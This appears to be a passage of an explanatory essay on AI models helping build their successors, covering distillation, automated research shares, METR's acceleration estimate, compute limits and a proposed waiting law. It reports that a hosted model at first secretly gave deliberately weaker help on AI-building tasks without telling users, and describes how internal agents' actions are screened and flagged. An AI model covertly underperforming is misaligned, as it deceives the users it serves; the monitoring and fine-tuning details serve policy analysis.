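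Blocking a model's answers on a subject does not fully protect that ability from distillation. Someone copying Fable 5 can still collect its answers about ordinary programming, even though its answers about writing exploits are blocked. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a model that copied Fable 5's coding and reasoning well enough might also gain some of its skill at writing exploits, and its owner could release it without a classifier.

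### Models that help build their successors

The closest AI counterpart to bootstrapping is a model that helps build the next model. In Zurich, people wrote every improvement and the compiler only translated it. Once they had compiled a new version twice, compiling it again changed nothing. A model that does research contributes to the improvements, and a better model may contribute more to the next round.

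Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people, given enough compute, and adds, "We are not there yet." OpenAI has not reached that point either. Its *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

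Anthropic estimated Claude's share of its research the same month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, and worked fully autonomously on none. On the scale used, which Epoch AI devised, a model leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) puts the share Claude led in February at under 1 percent.

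Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. Anthropic's models were therefore judging their own contribution. The 26 percent is also a share of the work, which may differ from Claude's share of the progress.

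Supervision in such a system is mostly automatic too. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report. Software checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and IT之家 reports that about 50 of those reached a human reviewer.

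### How much faster research has become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

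The estimate depends on the method. Other analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR thought AI might account for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and AI had not yet carried out a major training task independently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check the full case.

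Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. It applies whether the company observes such progress or only expects it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of this question, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 of November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future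 models.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and that the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The companies use different measures, so it is hard to tell how much their experiences differ.

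### Why compute still matters

Recipients of Pascal-P mainly needed skilled labor. AI models can now supply some of that labor, but building a stronger model also takes compute for the final training and the experiments leading up to it.

Cotra uses a simple model to show how much this matters. A model's capability depends on the compute used in training and on the quality of the methods. Suppose each has contributed half of past growth. To double the overall rate without faster growth in compute, methods have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra then assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods:

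rate of improvement in methods = √(labor × experiment compute)

To triple that rate with the same compute, a company needs nine times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten now that the easier ideas are gone. By the same formula, outsiders with as much labor as Anthropic but a hundredth of its compute for experiments would improve their methods a tenth as fast. The equal weighting of labor and compute is only an assumption, but if compute matters nearly this much, giving outsiders a model that can do research does not let them build its successor quickly.

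Restoring one missing capability takes much less compute than building a new model. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* needed only two processors, and good data was probably harder to obtain than computing time. A shortage of compute therefore protects a developer more against a rival's next model than against someone restoring particular knowledge to a downloaded one.

### Limits on using Fable 5 to build AI

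Anthropic also restricts how customers can use Fable 5 to build other advanced models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the system at first gave deliberately weaker help with work such as designing training pipelines or specialized chips, and did not tell the user. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. A comparable Pascal compiler would have detected that it was compiling another compiler and produced slow code without an error message.

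The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile", and many developers were angry. Anthropic soon changed the system so that it refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user either way. The Batch still objected to the restriction itself, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing programs.

One argument for the limit is safety, since a customer who builds an equally capable model can release it without safeguards. But the limit also protects Anthropic from competition, and Anthropic still uses Claude to build its own models. Wirth's group had no such conflict of interest, because it hoped recipients would soon write better compilers than the one it sent.

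### The proposed wait

These limits do not apply inside the company, where a new model can start contributing to its successor before the public sees it. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. This is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also include risk assessments and outside evaluators inside companies.

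Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For those 14 days, it will not use the new model for research to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

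Critics think the wait is too short to matter much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to a published model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the reasoning holds for any short wait.

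Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take.

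A wait could still be useful without slowing progress much if it let someone examine a model before other models came to depend on its work. Two weeks is very little time for that. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, which would just fit within the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

### What an originator can take back

| Released system | What extending it mainly takes | What the originator can take back |
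|---|---|---|
| Pascal-P on tape | Weeks or months of skilled work | Nothing |
| Open-weight model | Suitable data and some compute to restore a capability, far more to build a stronger model | Nothing |
| Hosted model | Many saved answers, another model and the compute to train it | Access, but not the saved answers |
| Model used only inside the company | A great deal of compute for experiments and training | Access, but not the knowledge gained from its research |

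Nobody can retrieve a mailed tape or downloaded weights, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within a day of receiving the government's order in June. A hosted release is therefore safer for a developer who is unsure what a model can do.

Other developers can still build something similar after a complete withdrawal, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than a year.
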